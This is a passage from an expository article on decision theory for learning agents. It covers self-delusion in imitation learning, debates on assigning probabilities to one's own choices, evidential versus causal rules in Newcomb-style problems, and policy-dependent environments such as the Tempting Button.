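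The correct answer also depends on the direction of causation. A host could wait for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it. Records of his games would look like records of the expert's games, since the player always wins. But here the choice causes the prize's location, so an agent that intervenes by choosing box 1 should be certain of finding the prize there.

### Repeated choices

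Over many rounds, the agent should condition on all its past observations and treat all its past actions as interventions. Its beliefs about the hidden state are then

P(s | do(a_1 … a_t), o_1 … o_t) ∝ P(s) · P(o_1 | s, a_1) · … · P(o_t | s, h_{t−1}, a_t)

The agent can choose an action by drawing a hidden state at random according to its beliefs and doing what the expert would do if that state were the true one. This method, Thompson sampling, was already familiar in reinforcement learning. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the causal graph and say that, under broad conditions, the agent comes to act as the expert would.

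A slot machine with five arms illustrates the difference. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 0.2 to 1/13, or about 0.08. If it conditions on the pull, the loss still divides the odds that arm 3 is best by three, but the pull multiplies them by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. The probability then rises to 1/3. Each further loss on arm 3 doubles its odds against any other arm, so a long series of losses can convince the agent that arm 3 is best.

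Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. One agent that conditioned on its actions pulled the same inferior arm 19 times and won only five times. Over the last five rounds of each run, the conditioning agents chose the best arm in 5 of 15 pulls, and the intervening agents in 14 of 15. Six runs only illustrate the difference, and the calculation above explains why it arises.

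Conditioning and intervening give the same result if the agent can see everything that guided the expert, as when a label on the box shows where the prize is. They give nearly the same result if the observations soon reveal the hidden state, which is why Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical settings. The danger is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the agent has no way to get better ones.

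Language models learn to predict text that people have written, and they can mistake their own output for evidence because it becomes part of the text they continue. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it. That sentence would be good evidence about the menu if a restaurant employee had written it, because the employee has seen the menu, but it is no evidence if the assistant guessed it. Retraining a model on its own output would reinforce such errors.

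Choosing a goal can cause the same mistake. Some systems plan by copying what the expert tended to do in cases that ended well. Suppose farmers who know the forecast plant rice in wet years and wheat in dry ones, and the best harvests come in wet years. Such a system will recommend rice when its goal is a large harvest. But setting that goal does not make the year wet, so rice may be the wrong crop.

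One remedy is to train the system on its own mistakes. The system predicts the expert's action, then acts itself. The expert reveals what he would have done, and the training scores the prediction against that answer while the game continues from the system's action. This requires an expert who knows the hidden state and is available throughout training. With recordings alone, training cannot continue once the system departs from the recorded action. The system cannot switch to a recording in which the expert made the other choice, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that game. More recordings do not help, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded the problem as open.

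### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The standard model never requires the agent to assign a probability to its own next action. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, goes further and argues, as Wolfgang Spohn had in the 1970s, that a person should not assign one while she is still deciding. Levi applies this only to the choice at hand, so the cook can still estimate how likely she is to make an omelet next week, or how likely another cook is to use the saucer.

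Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, the cook cannot give probability 0 or 1 to an option she is still considering. On the strong version, she cannot give it any probability. The dispute is mainly about the strong version, which restricts more than her probabilities for the options themselves.

Consider the smoker from the first section, whose chance of a long life is 0.6 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits. If she also puts her overall chance of a long life at 0.7, simple arithmetic determines how likely she thinks she is to quit:

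P(quit) = (0.7 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.5

If she may not have a probability for quitting, she may not have one for living long either. But her decision needs only the 0.6 and the 0.8, which are conditional on her act. The probabilities in an environment function are also conditional on acts. Rabinowicz therefore thinks much of decision theory could survive the strong thesis. Jeffrey's original theory could not, because it assigns probabilities to acts.

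Levi thinks the consequences are larger and affect game theory, for instance. Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium assumes that each player assigns probabilities to every combination of actions, including their own. A correlated equilibrium is a solution in which players' choices may be statistically linked. Levi also denies that Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, is a proper decision problem.

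### Betting on one's own acts

Spohn's first argument starts from the idea that a person's probability for an event is her betting rate, the fair price of a bet on the event divided by the amount it pays if she wins. At a betting rate of 2/3, she would pay up to 2 for a bet that pays 3. But a bet that she will perform an act also gives her a reason to perform it, so the price she would pay does not measure how probable she thought the act was.

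The cook's expected utility is 8.6 for the saucer and 8.0 for the bowl. A bet that costs 2 and pays 3 if she uses the bowl, with both amounts in units of utility, raises the bowl's expected utility to 8.0 + 1 = 9.0, so she should accept it and use the bowl. A bet that costs 0.4 and pays 0.6 on the same condition has the same ratio of price to payment, 2/3, but raises the bowl's expected utility only to 8.2, so she should refuse it and use the saucer. Whether she should accept depends on the net gain, so no betting rate describes her behaviour.

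Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain to use the bowl once she has taken the first bet. If she doubted that, she might refuse that bet. He then gives a better argument that doesn't require this certainty. Offering her a bet on the bowl makes her more likely to use it, so her response cannot measure how likely she was to use it before the offer.

Rabinowicz accepts this much but rejects the conclusion that she had no probability to measure, and he seems right. A thermometer that warms a drop of water cannot give us the drop's original temperature, but the drop still had one. Ordinary bets can have a similar defect, since a stranger's eagerness to bet against rain may be a sign that he has seen the forecast.

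Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would in principle avoid the problem. The cook agrees to a price before learning whether she must buy or sell the bet, and she has no idea which is more likely. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she uses the bowl, and she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will. She would expect to lose 1 if she bought at a price of 4 or sold at a price of 2. If she guards against the worse case, she accepts only a price of 3, which reveals her probability without giving her a reason to favour either act. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because as soon as she suspects which side she will get, she has a motive to change her choice.

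Levi's argument relies on the cook's control over the outcome. Suppose a bet pays 1 if she uses the saucer, which she prefers to do anyway. She can buy the bet and then make sure she wins it, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 1. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain to use the saucer. Levi also holds that an option is not available to someone who is certain she will not take it. The saucer would then be her only available option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, he concludes that she should have no probabilities for her options.

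Rabinowicz objects that someone willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but would not want to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Likewise, the cook should pay nearly 1 for the bet only if she is sure she will then use the saucer. Levi answers that this doubt does not arise, because she controls both choices. If she considers the bet apart from her power to choose the saucer, she is predicting rather than deliberating.

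They are describing different prices. The price at which the cook would buy the bet and also ensure that she wins it reflects what she controls and prefers. Levi says that such a price does not reveal a degree of belief, and that his argument holds only if we equate probabilities with betting rates. Without that premise, he claims only that probabilities for one's options would be useless for deliberation, not that they are incoherent.

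In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) questions other steps. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since she may have evidence of past lapses. Even if she is certain, she may not yet know which option is rational. A chess program can predict with certainty that it will play whichever move its search rates highest, but it cannot identify that move until the search is over. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent would see the best option at once, but Hájek says she would then have no need to deliberate. Finally, he argues that someone can be certain she will not do something and still be able to do it, just as a diner who is sure she will order red wine can still order white.

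### Evidence about one's own choice

Other arguments for the thesis concern evidence instead of bets. Huw Price has argued that from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she often has more evidence than anyone else. She knows what she did in similar situations, and she may notice a slight inclination towards one option that nobody else can detect. Suppose someone is torn between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. It seems natural for her to think she is now more likely to accept that offer, even though she is still deciding.

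Hájek also finds it strange that probabilities should disappear when deliberation begins. At noon, a diner may think she is equally likely to choose red or white wine that evening. At seven she opens the menu and starts to deliberate, and according to the thesis she must give up this estimate, although she has learned nothing that counts against it.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, compare the diner to a detective who was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it and is now thinking about a new clue. Reporting her confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, but she has not yet replaced that figure with another. This shows that temporary gaps in a person's probabilities need not be irrational. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the detective has a new clue that puts her old estimate in doubt, while the diner has only a question she must answer.

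Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, takes a middle position. He thinks people's beliefs about their own decisions are needed to explain how they come to act, but not to justify what they do. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. On his account, as the saucer begins to look better, the cook becomes more confident that she will decide to use it, and when she is certain, she has decided. She may set aside evidence about what she usually does, because her growing confidence supplies its own evidence.

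Liu and Price argue that this is close to the view Joyce opposes. Ramsey would say that the cook forms an intention and then believes she will act on it, while Joyce counts the belief as part of the intention. Both deny that she discovers what she will do in the way she discovers whether the egg is good.

### Whether the probabilities have a use

Spohn's simplest argument is that probabilities for one's own acts serve no purpose, since a decision maker picks the act she likes best, however likely she was to pick it. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Rabinowicz answers that these probabilities could be useless without being harmful, and that they may have a modest use. For example, someone who is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can skip thinking about it in detail.

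Spohn is right about the cook's choice. Her leaning towards the saucer has no bearing on whether the egg is good, so it changes none of the numbers in her calculation. But this depends on the graph having no arrow from the hidden state to the action. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, analyses a case devised by the philosopher Andy Egan that has such an arrow.

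An assassin has her gun aimed at King Alfred. Thirty per cent of people in her position have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, and they miss. Only 10 per cent of those without it shoot, and they hit. Killing the king is worth 10 to her, missing him −10 and holding fire 0. If she gives the lesion its initial probability of 0.3, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it seems she should shoot.

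That calculation applies when she thinks she probably won't shoot, since her probability of shooting is only 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. Once she notices that she favours shooting, she should raise her probability that she will shoot, and therefore her probability that she has the lesion. If the first rises to 0.52, for instance, the second rises to 0.7. Shooting is then worth −4, and she should prefer not to shoot. As she leans towards not shooting, the lesion becomes less likely and shooting looks better again.

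Treating the shot as an intervention does not remove this difficulty. Pulling the trigger does not give her a lesion, so do(shoot) does not change the probability that she has one. But she has observed her own inclination to shoot, which is evidence about the lesion before she acts. Joyce concludes that she should take this evidence into account before acting. Her deliberation settles when she is 40 per cent likely to shoot and 50 per cent likely to have the lesion. Both acts are then worth 0, and Joyce thinks she may rationally do either, whereas Egan holds that only refraining is rational.

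The figure of 40 per cent assumes fixed shooting rates of 70 per cent for people with the lesion and 10 per cent for people without it. The assassin could instead hold fixed the chance that she has the lesion given each act, at 75 per cent if she shoots and 12.5 per cent if she does not. Her deliberation would then settle at a 60 per cent chance of shooting. Joyce leans towards the first approach, which treats her act as partly an effect of the lesion, but says he has no principled argument against the second.

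## Environments that carry information about the agent's choice

The assassin's lesion affects both whether she shoots and what happens if she does. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study decision problems with this structure. They keep the actions and percepts of the standard model but add an arrow from the hidden state s to the action a. For a single choice, the joint distribution is then

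P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The new factor, P(a | s), is the probability that the agent will choose a if the hidden state is s. The hidden state can include facts about the agent that she has no access to, such as an undiagnosed infection. Her action can therefore influence the percept and also be evidence about s. In one of the paper's examples, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

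If P(a | s) is the same for every s, the action is no evidence about s, and the standard model gives the right answer. Otherwise, we need a rule for whether the agent should use the evidence her action gives about s when she chooses.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, and otherwise left the box empty. She knows these rules but not whether the opaque box is empty. Philosophers call her options one-boxing and two-boxing.

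In the version that Everitt and colleagues calculate, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full or empty, and each has prior probability 1/2. The predictor errs with probability ε:

P(one-box | full) = P(two-box | empty) = 1 − ε

The money does not cause her choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a more accurate graph of the problem by including her predisposition, which influences both the prediction and the choice. Adding it does not change the calculations below.

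Savage's rule needs the probability of each percept under each action, and the joint distribution doesn't settle which probability that is. The usual advice, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats, is to pick states that are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out two ways to divide Newcomb's problem into states. With ε = 0.01, Savage's formula gives these values in dollars:

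| States | Probabilities | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| box full, box empty | 0.5, 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| prediction right, prediction wrong | 0.99, 0.01 | 990,000 | 11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the states can be described as the opaque box being full or empty, or as the prediction being right or wrong. Each pair is independent of the agent's choice either causally or probabilistically, but not both. Her choice has no effect on what is in the box, but the two are correlated. The prediction has a 0.99 chance of being right whichever option she takes, but her choice does affect whether it is right. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes would make the prediction wrong.

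Evidential and causal decision theory each settle the matter by specifying the missing probability. The evidential rule conditions on the action, and the causal rule intervenes on it, which deletes the factor P(a | s):

Evidential: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes is 0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99. The evidential value of one-boxing is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The causal rule keeps the probability at 0.5 for both options, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Under this rule, two-boxing is $1,000 ahead for any prior.

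The evidential rule favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's error rate ε is below 0.4995, so the rules disagree even if the predictor is right only 50.1 per cent of the time. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60 per cent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one, and finds no consensus after 57 years of debate. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing.

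### The toxoplasmosis problem

One-boxers nearly always leave rich, which makes the evidential rule look attractive. Everitt and colleagues also describe a case where it looks foolish. In an imaginary world, half the population has a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. When handed a kitten, 80 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of healthy people will pet it. Petting a kitten has a utility of 1, and being ill has a utility of -10.

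A person who pets the kitten has a 0.8 probability of being infected, and one who does not has a 0.2 probability. The evidential values are

pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

do not pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

The causal rule leaves the probability of infection at 0.5, so petting is worth −4 and not petting is worth −5. An evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about an infection she already has or doesn't.

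This is an updated form of the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians would call the lesion a confounder. They routinely try to separate the correlations that confounders produce from the effects of a treatment.

### Planning over several steps

In a longer interaction, the hidden state can influence every action and every percept:

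μ(s, h_t) = μ(s) · μ(a_1 | s) · μ(e_1 | s, a_1) · … · μ(a_t | s, h_{t−1}) · μ(e_t | s, h_{t−1}, a_t)

The factors μ(a_t | s, h_{t−1}) are the agent's beliefs about her own behaviour. Everitt and colleagues require them to be greater than zero for every action. Without this condition, an evidential agent could not evaluate an action she was sure not to take, just as Emmy could not work out the value of the five-dollar bill. Because the agent's actual policy is deterministic, the condition means that her model of herself does not match it exactly. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch and assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter for planning.

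The agent plans up to a fixed last step m. In all three of the paper's rules, the value of taking a_t after a history h is an average over the next percept:

V(h, a_t) = Σ_{e_t} p(e_t) · (u(e_t) + V(h a_t e_t))

Here u(e_t) is the utility of the percept, and the last term is the value of continuing with the same policy. The policy must also be time-consistent, which means that at every history it picks the action with the highest value at that point. This stops the agent from relying on plans that she would later abandon. The rules differ in the probability p(e_t):

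Action-evidential: μ(e_t | h, a_t)

Policy-evidential: μ(e_t | h, a_t, π_{t+1:m})

Causal: μ(e_t | h, do(a_t))

The action-evidential rule conditions only on the next action, while the policy-evidential rule also conditions on π_{t+1:m}, the agent's plan for all later steps. For example, someone deciding whether to see a doctor could treat only that decision as evidence about her health, or she could also treat as evidence what she would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

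Causal theory does not divide in this way. If the agent intervenes on all her future actions, every factor μ(a_k | s, h_{k−1}) for those actions disappears. The remaining factors for later percepts sum to 1, because some percept must follow each action. What is left is the same formula as for intervening on a_t alone:

Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e_t | s, h, a_t)

When the agent conditions on her plan, the factors for future actions stay in the calculation. They can change the weight of each hidden state, and even the weight of the next percept when the state is known.

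This proof assumes that the graph has no variable for the policy. MacDermott and colleagues add one and let the prediction depend on it. Intervening on the policy then changes the prediction, so a causal agent that chooses its policy this way takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

The causal rule also treats an action differently once it is in the past, because the weight μ(s | h) depends on the whole history, including the agent's own earlier actions. Ortega and colleagues' imitator treated all its past actions as interventions, but their model described an expert. This model describes the agent herself, so her past behaviour is evidence. Even so, the rule gives a strange result in the toxoplasmosis problem. A causal agent would pay up to 5 for an immediate cure before petting the kitten and up to 8 just afterwards, although petting has no effect on her health.

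### Looking, signing and seeing a doctor

Everitt and colleagues programmed all three rules and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Newcomb with precommitment | do not sign, one-box | do not sign, one-box | sign, one-box |
| Newcomb with looking | do not look, one-box | do not look, one-box | indifferent to looking, two-box |
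| Toxoplasmosis | do not pet | do not pet | pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | doctor, do not pet | no doctor, do not pet | doctor, pet |

In Newcomb's problem with precommitment, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that requires her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If she signs, she will take only the opaque box and the predictor will fill it, so every decision rule values signing at $700,000. A causal agent signs because she would otherwise take both boxes, which she values at $501,000. An evidential agent doesn't sign because she intends to take only the opaque box anyway and expects $990,000 without the contract.

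In Newcomb with looking, the agent may open the opaque box before choosing. Once she knows what is in it, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so even an evidential agent takes the extra $1,000. An action-evidential agent expects 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $489,000 not to look, even though looking is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

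The two evidential rules give different reasons for not looking. Looking and then one-boxing regardless of the contents is worth 500,000 under the action-evidential rule, because the decision to look is no evidence about the contents. The same plan is worth 990,000 under the policy-evidential rule, because people who carry it out nearly always have a full box. But the plan is not time-consistent, since after looking the agent would rather take both boxes. The plan she would actually follow, looking and then two-boxing, is worth only 11,000 under this rule.

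Sequential toxoplasmosis is the one problem in the table where the evidential rules recommend different actions. As before, half the population is infected. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, and infected and healthy people are equally likely to do so. Treatment lowers utility by 4 and prevents the illness. A healthy person who stays at home always meets a kitten. An infected person who stays at home meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. An infected person who meets a kitten falls ill afterwards, whether or not she pets it.

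We start with the later choice, whether to pet the kitten. Among people who stay at home and meet a kitten, one in six is infected. If a person in this group does not pet it, the evidential probability of infection falls to 1/21, so not petting is worth −10/21, or about −0.48. If she pets it, the probability rises to 4/9, and petting is worth about −3.44. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten. A causal agent keeps the probability at 1/6 either way. She values petting at −0.67 and not petting at −1.67, so she would pet it.

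At the first step, an action-evidential agent who stays at home has a 0.4 chance of falling ill at once and a 0.6 chance of meeting a kitten. It values staying at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.29, so it chooses the doctor, which has a value of −4. A causal agent values staying at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.67) = −4.4, so it also chooses the doctor.

A policy-evidential agent considers only histories that fit her complete plan of staying at home and not petting any kitten. There are three:

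| Hidden state | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| infected | meets a kitten, does not pet it | 0.01 |
| infected | falls ill at once | 0.10 |
| healthy | meets a kitten, does not pet it | 0.20 |

These probabilities add up to 0.31. Given the plan, the chance of falling ill at once is 0.10 / 0.31 = 0.32 instead of 0.4, and staying at home is worth −3.55, so she skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that she takes the fact that she would not pet a kitten as evidence that she is healthy.

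The arithmetic supports this explanation less well than it seems to. The paper gets the figure of 0.10 partly by assigning a probability of 1/2 to the action that follows falling ill at once. No kitten is present then and the action has no effect, but the model still needs a probability for it. If only one action were possible there, the second row would be 0.20, staying at home would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor. If the model instead gave one of these actions a probability of 0.1, the agent could raise the value of staying at home to −1.30 by planning to take that action if she fell ill.

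Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that an agent might plan to do unlikely things after rain in order to make rain less likely. They answer that most such plans are not time-consistent, because an unlikely action is usually not the best one. This answer fails when the later actions are equally good, as they are after the agent has fallen ill. The rule conditions on actions in possible histories, not on the agent's disposition towards kittens. An agent who falls ill at once never gets to display that disposition. If she could condition on it, her probability of infection would be 0.2, and staying at home would be worth −2.

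Later work on agents that predict their own actions has used the action-evidential rule. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adopt it partly because it gives similar agents new ways to cooperate. The rule also suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Meulemans and colleagues do not use the policy-evidential rule because they find it hard to formalise in their setting. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that follows a similar rule, but call it "somewhat short-sighted" because it ignores what the agent intends to do later.

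### What belongs in the hidden state

The causal rule assumes that the action cannot affect the hidden state. All other uncertainty about the percept goes into μ(e | s, a), where any difference between actions counts as an effect of the action. The action the rule selects can therefore depend on whether the modeller puts the uncertainty in the hidden state or in μ.

Suppose we rewrite the toxoplasmosis problem with a single hidden state that has probability 1. The infection is now part of the percept, which is "ill" with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after not petting. The probabilities of all actions and percepts are the same as before, so the evidential values are still −7 and −2. But the causal values are now also −7 and −2, because there are no other hidden states to keep fixed, so the causal agent stops petting kittens. Everitt and colleagues show that any environment can be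 rewritten this way, and that with a single hidden state the causal rule always agrees with the action-evidential one.

The rewritten model wrongly implies that petting a kitten causes illness. As in the sprinkler example, the modeller cannot detect the mistake from the probabilities alone and has to know that the infection came first.

Causal decision theorists have proposed principles for choosing the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms used complete specifications of the factors that an act may not influence as states. David Lewis used hypotheses about how everything the agent cares about depends causally on what she does. The modeller still needs causal knowledge to apply either proposal.

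MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could get that knowledge. To apply the evidential rule, one only needs to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they choose and how they fare. The causal rule requires an experiment that assigns actions at random. If we randomly told people either to pet a kitten or to leave it alone, about half of each group would turn out to be infected. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would also have to be unable to foresee the assignment.

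Everitt and colleagues leave open the question of what to put in the hidden state in general. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) allow that representing an action as a single node in a causal graph may be a useful shortcut, but they doubt that it lets causal decision theory identify the best action.

### The case for each rule

Causal theorists argue that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at signs of one. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are already fixed, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever they are. Evidential theorists reply that people who follow evidential theory end up richer. They can also say, as the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* does, that on the causal view rational people sometimes choose an act when a more desirable one is available.

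Causal decision theorists respond that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. A two-boxer who finds $1,000 could not have got a million by choosing differently, because her opaque box was already empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even though one-boxing is irrational afterwards. The contract in Newcomb with precommitment lets an agent buy that disposition.

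Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by whether the agent gets the most utility. By this standard she should one-box and pet the kitten, so neither theory is right about both. But to say which rule gets the agent the most utility, we have to decide which facts would have been different if she had followed another rule.

Sjölander asks how people would fare on average if a policymaker could get all of them to follow a given decision theory. He proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory if people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through what they do. The toxoplasmosis problem meets the second condition because the theory a person follows doesn't affect whether they have the parasite.

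In Newcomb's problem, that condition fails if the predictor can detect which theory people follow. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow causal theory instead of evidential theory. Switching to causal theory gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it pays only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, Δ is zero because changing theories doesn't alter those traits, and two-boxers do better. If the predictor can tell exactly how people reason, Δ is 1 and two-boxers lose $999,000. This explains the split verdict but doesn't settle the original dispute, because a causal theorist can agree that it would be better to have been an evidential agent and still take both boxes.

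Neal hopes to settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem with realistic cases. He describes predictors that sort people into categories, such as students of philosophy with a certain medical history, and forecast what most people in each category would do. Such a predictor can be accurate enough, without fantastic powers, for the evidential rule to recommend one-boxing, but Neal thinks one should clearly take both boxes. He makes an exception for predictors so accurate that they must simulate the person's thoughts. Horwich (2022), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, denies that intuitions about familiar decisions can settle the dispute.

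Neal's cases also show how easily an action can stop providing evidence. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. Before choosing, she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box's contents, so the evidential rule also recommends two-boxing.

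Ellery Eells built a general defence of evidential theory on this idea. If the hidden state influences a person's choice only through desires she can notice, then noticing them gives her all the evidence about the state that her choice would have provided. Suppose the parasite causes a craving for cats, which 80 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of healthy people feel, and that the craving alone determines how likely someone is to pet a kitten. Someone who notices the craving has a 0.8 probability of being infected whether or not she pets the kitten. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −8, so an evidential agent pets the kitten.

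The defence works only for agents who know themselves well. Lewis objected that some people do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of choice should guide them too. The theories can also recommend different choices when the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. The models of Everitt and colleagues allow for this because they define the hidden state as information the agent lacks.

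### What the hidden state cannot represent

Everitt and colleagues admit that their agents are not fully physicalistic, because they do not model themselves as part of the environment. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent plays against a copy of its own program, the copy will defect if and only if the agent does. A causal graph of this kind leaves out that connection, which is logical, like the one between Emmy and her distant duplicate.

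We could include the agent's program in the hidden state s, but if the program is deterministic, P(a | s) is 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, which violates the requirement that every action have positive probability. If we leave some room for chance, an evidential agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its copy can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, while a causal agent treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects.

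MacDermott and colleagues discuss a third option, intervening on the output of the program everywhere it runs, so that the agent's choice and the copy's change together. We can often imagine the result of such an intervention, but nobody has yet explained how to determine it by observation or experiment.

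## Environments that respond to the policy as well as the action

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the woman does anything, so it responds to what it expects of her and not to her action. The models of Everitt and colleagues represent this through a hidden state that is correlated with the action. A more direct approach makes the policy an input to the environment. The standard environment function μ(e | h, a) then becomes

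μ(e | π, h, a)

In a policy-dependent environment, the next percept can depend on everything the agent would do in other situations, as well as on what it has done.

An environment can respond to an agent's policy even without a predictor that has strange powers. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each morning whether to drive cautiously or aggressively. Other drivers cannot tell which, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and the manufacturer learns from the records that caution prevents accidents but makes journeys slightly longer. If the manufacturer then makes every car cautious, drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take even longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment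 correctly measured the effects of cautious actions, but it did not measure the effects of a policy of always driving cautiously.

### Extended environments

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use the term "extended" for environments that take the policy as an input. They picture the environment as secretly running a copy of the agent to determine what the agent would do. Trying the real agent on one path and then rewinding the game would not be equivalent, because the agent would remember the first path.

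In a standard environment, two agents that act alike on every history they can reach earn the same expected reward. A short example from Alexander and colleagues proves that this is not always true in extended environments. Let h* be the history in which the agent has taken action b and received a certain observation with no reward. Whatever the agent does at the first step, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent would take action a after h*, and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0.

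One agent takes action a after every history. Another does the same except after h*, where it takes b. Neither takes b at the first step, so neither ever reaches h*, and both take action a forever. Yet the first agent earns 1 and the second earns 0. Here the reward depends entirely on the plan for a situation the agent is certain to avoid, whereas the cook's plans for such situations did not affect her value.

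Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Alexander and colleagues include extended environments in the sum and treat the result as a measure of self-reflection. They argue that an agent that never considers its own hypothetical behaviour would find many of these environments unpredictable. No computer can calculate the measure exactly, and its ranking of agents depends on the choice of universal computer. The measure also depends only on results, so a lookup table with the right entries would score well without any self-reflection.

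### The Tempting Button

One of the extended environments shows how an action that always pays can belong to a losing policy. On each turn, the agent is in a room that has a button with probability 0.25. If there is a button, pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the agent's action has no effect, and the reward depends on what it would have done if there had been one:

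| Room | Agent would push a button | Agent would not push a button |
|---|---|---|
| Button (25 per cent of turns) | 1 | −1 |
| No button (75 per cent of turns) | −1 | 1 |

Always pushing earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing earns 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p, so one that decides by tossing a fair coin averages 0.

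Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns, five times each. The formula 0.5 − p converts their scores into approximate rates of pushing:

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 95 per cent |
| DQN | −0.47 | 97 per cent |
| A2C | −0.50 | 100 per cent |
| PPO | −0.24 | 74 per cent |

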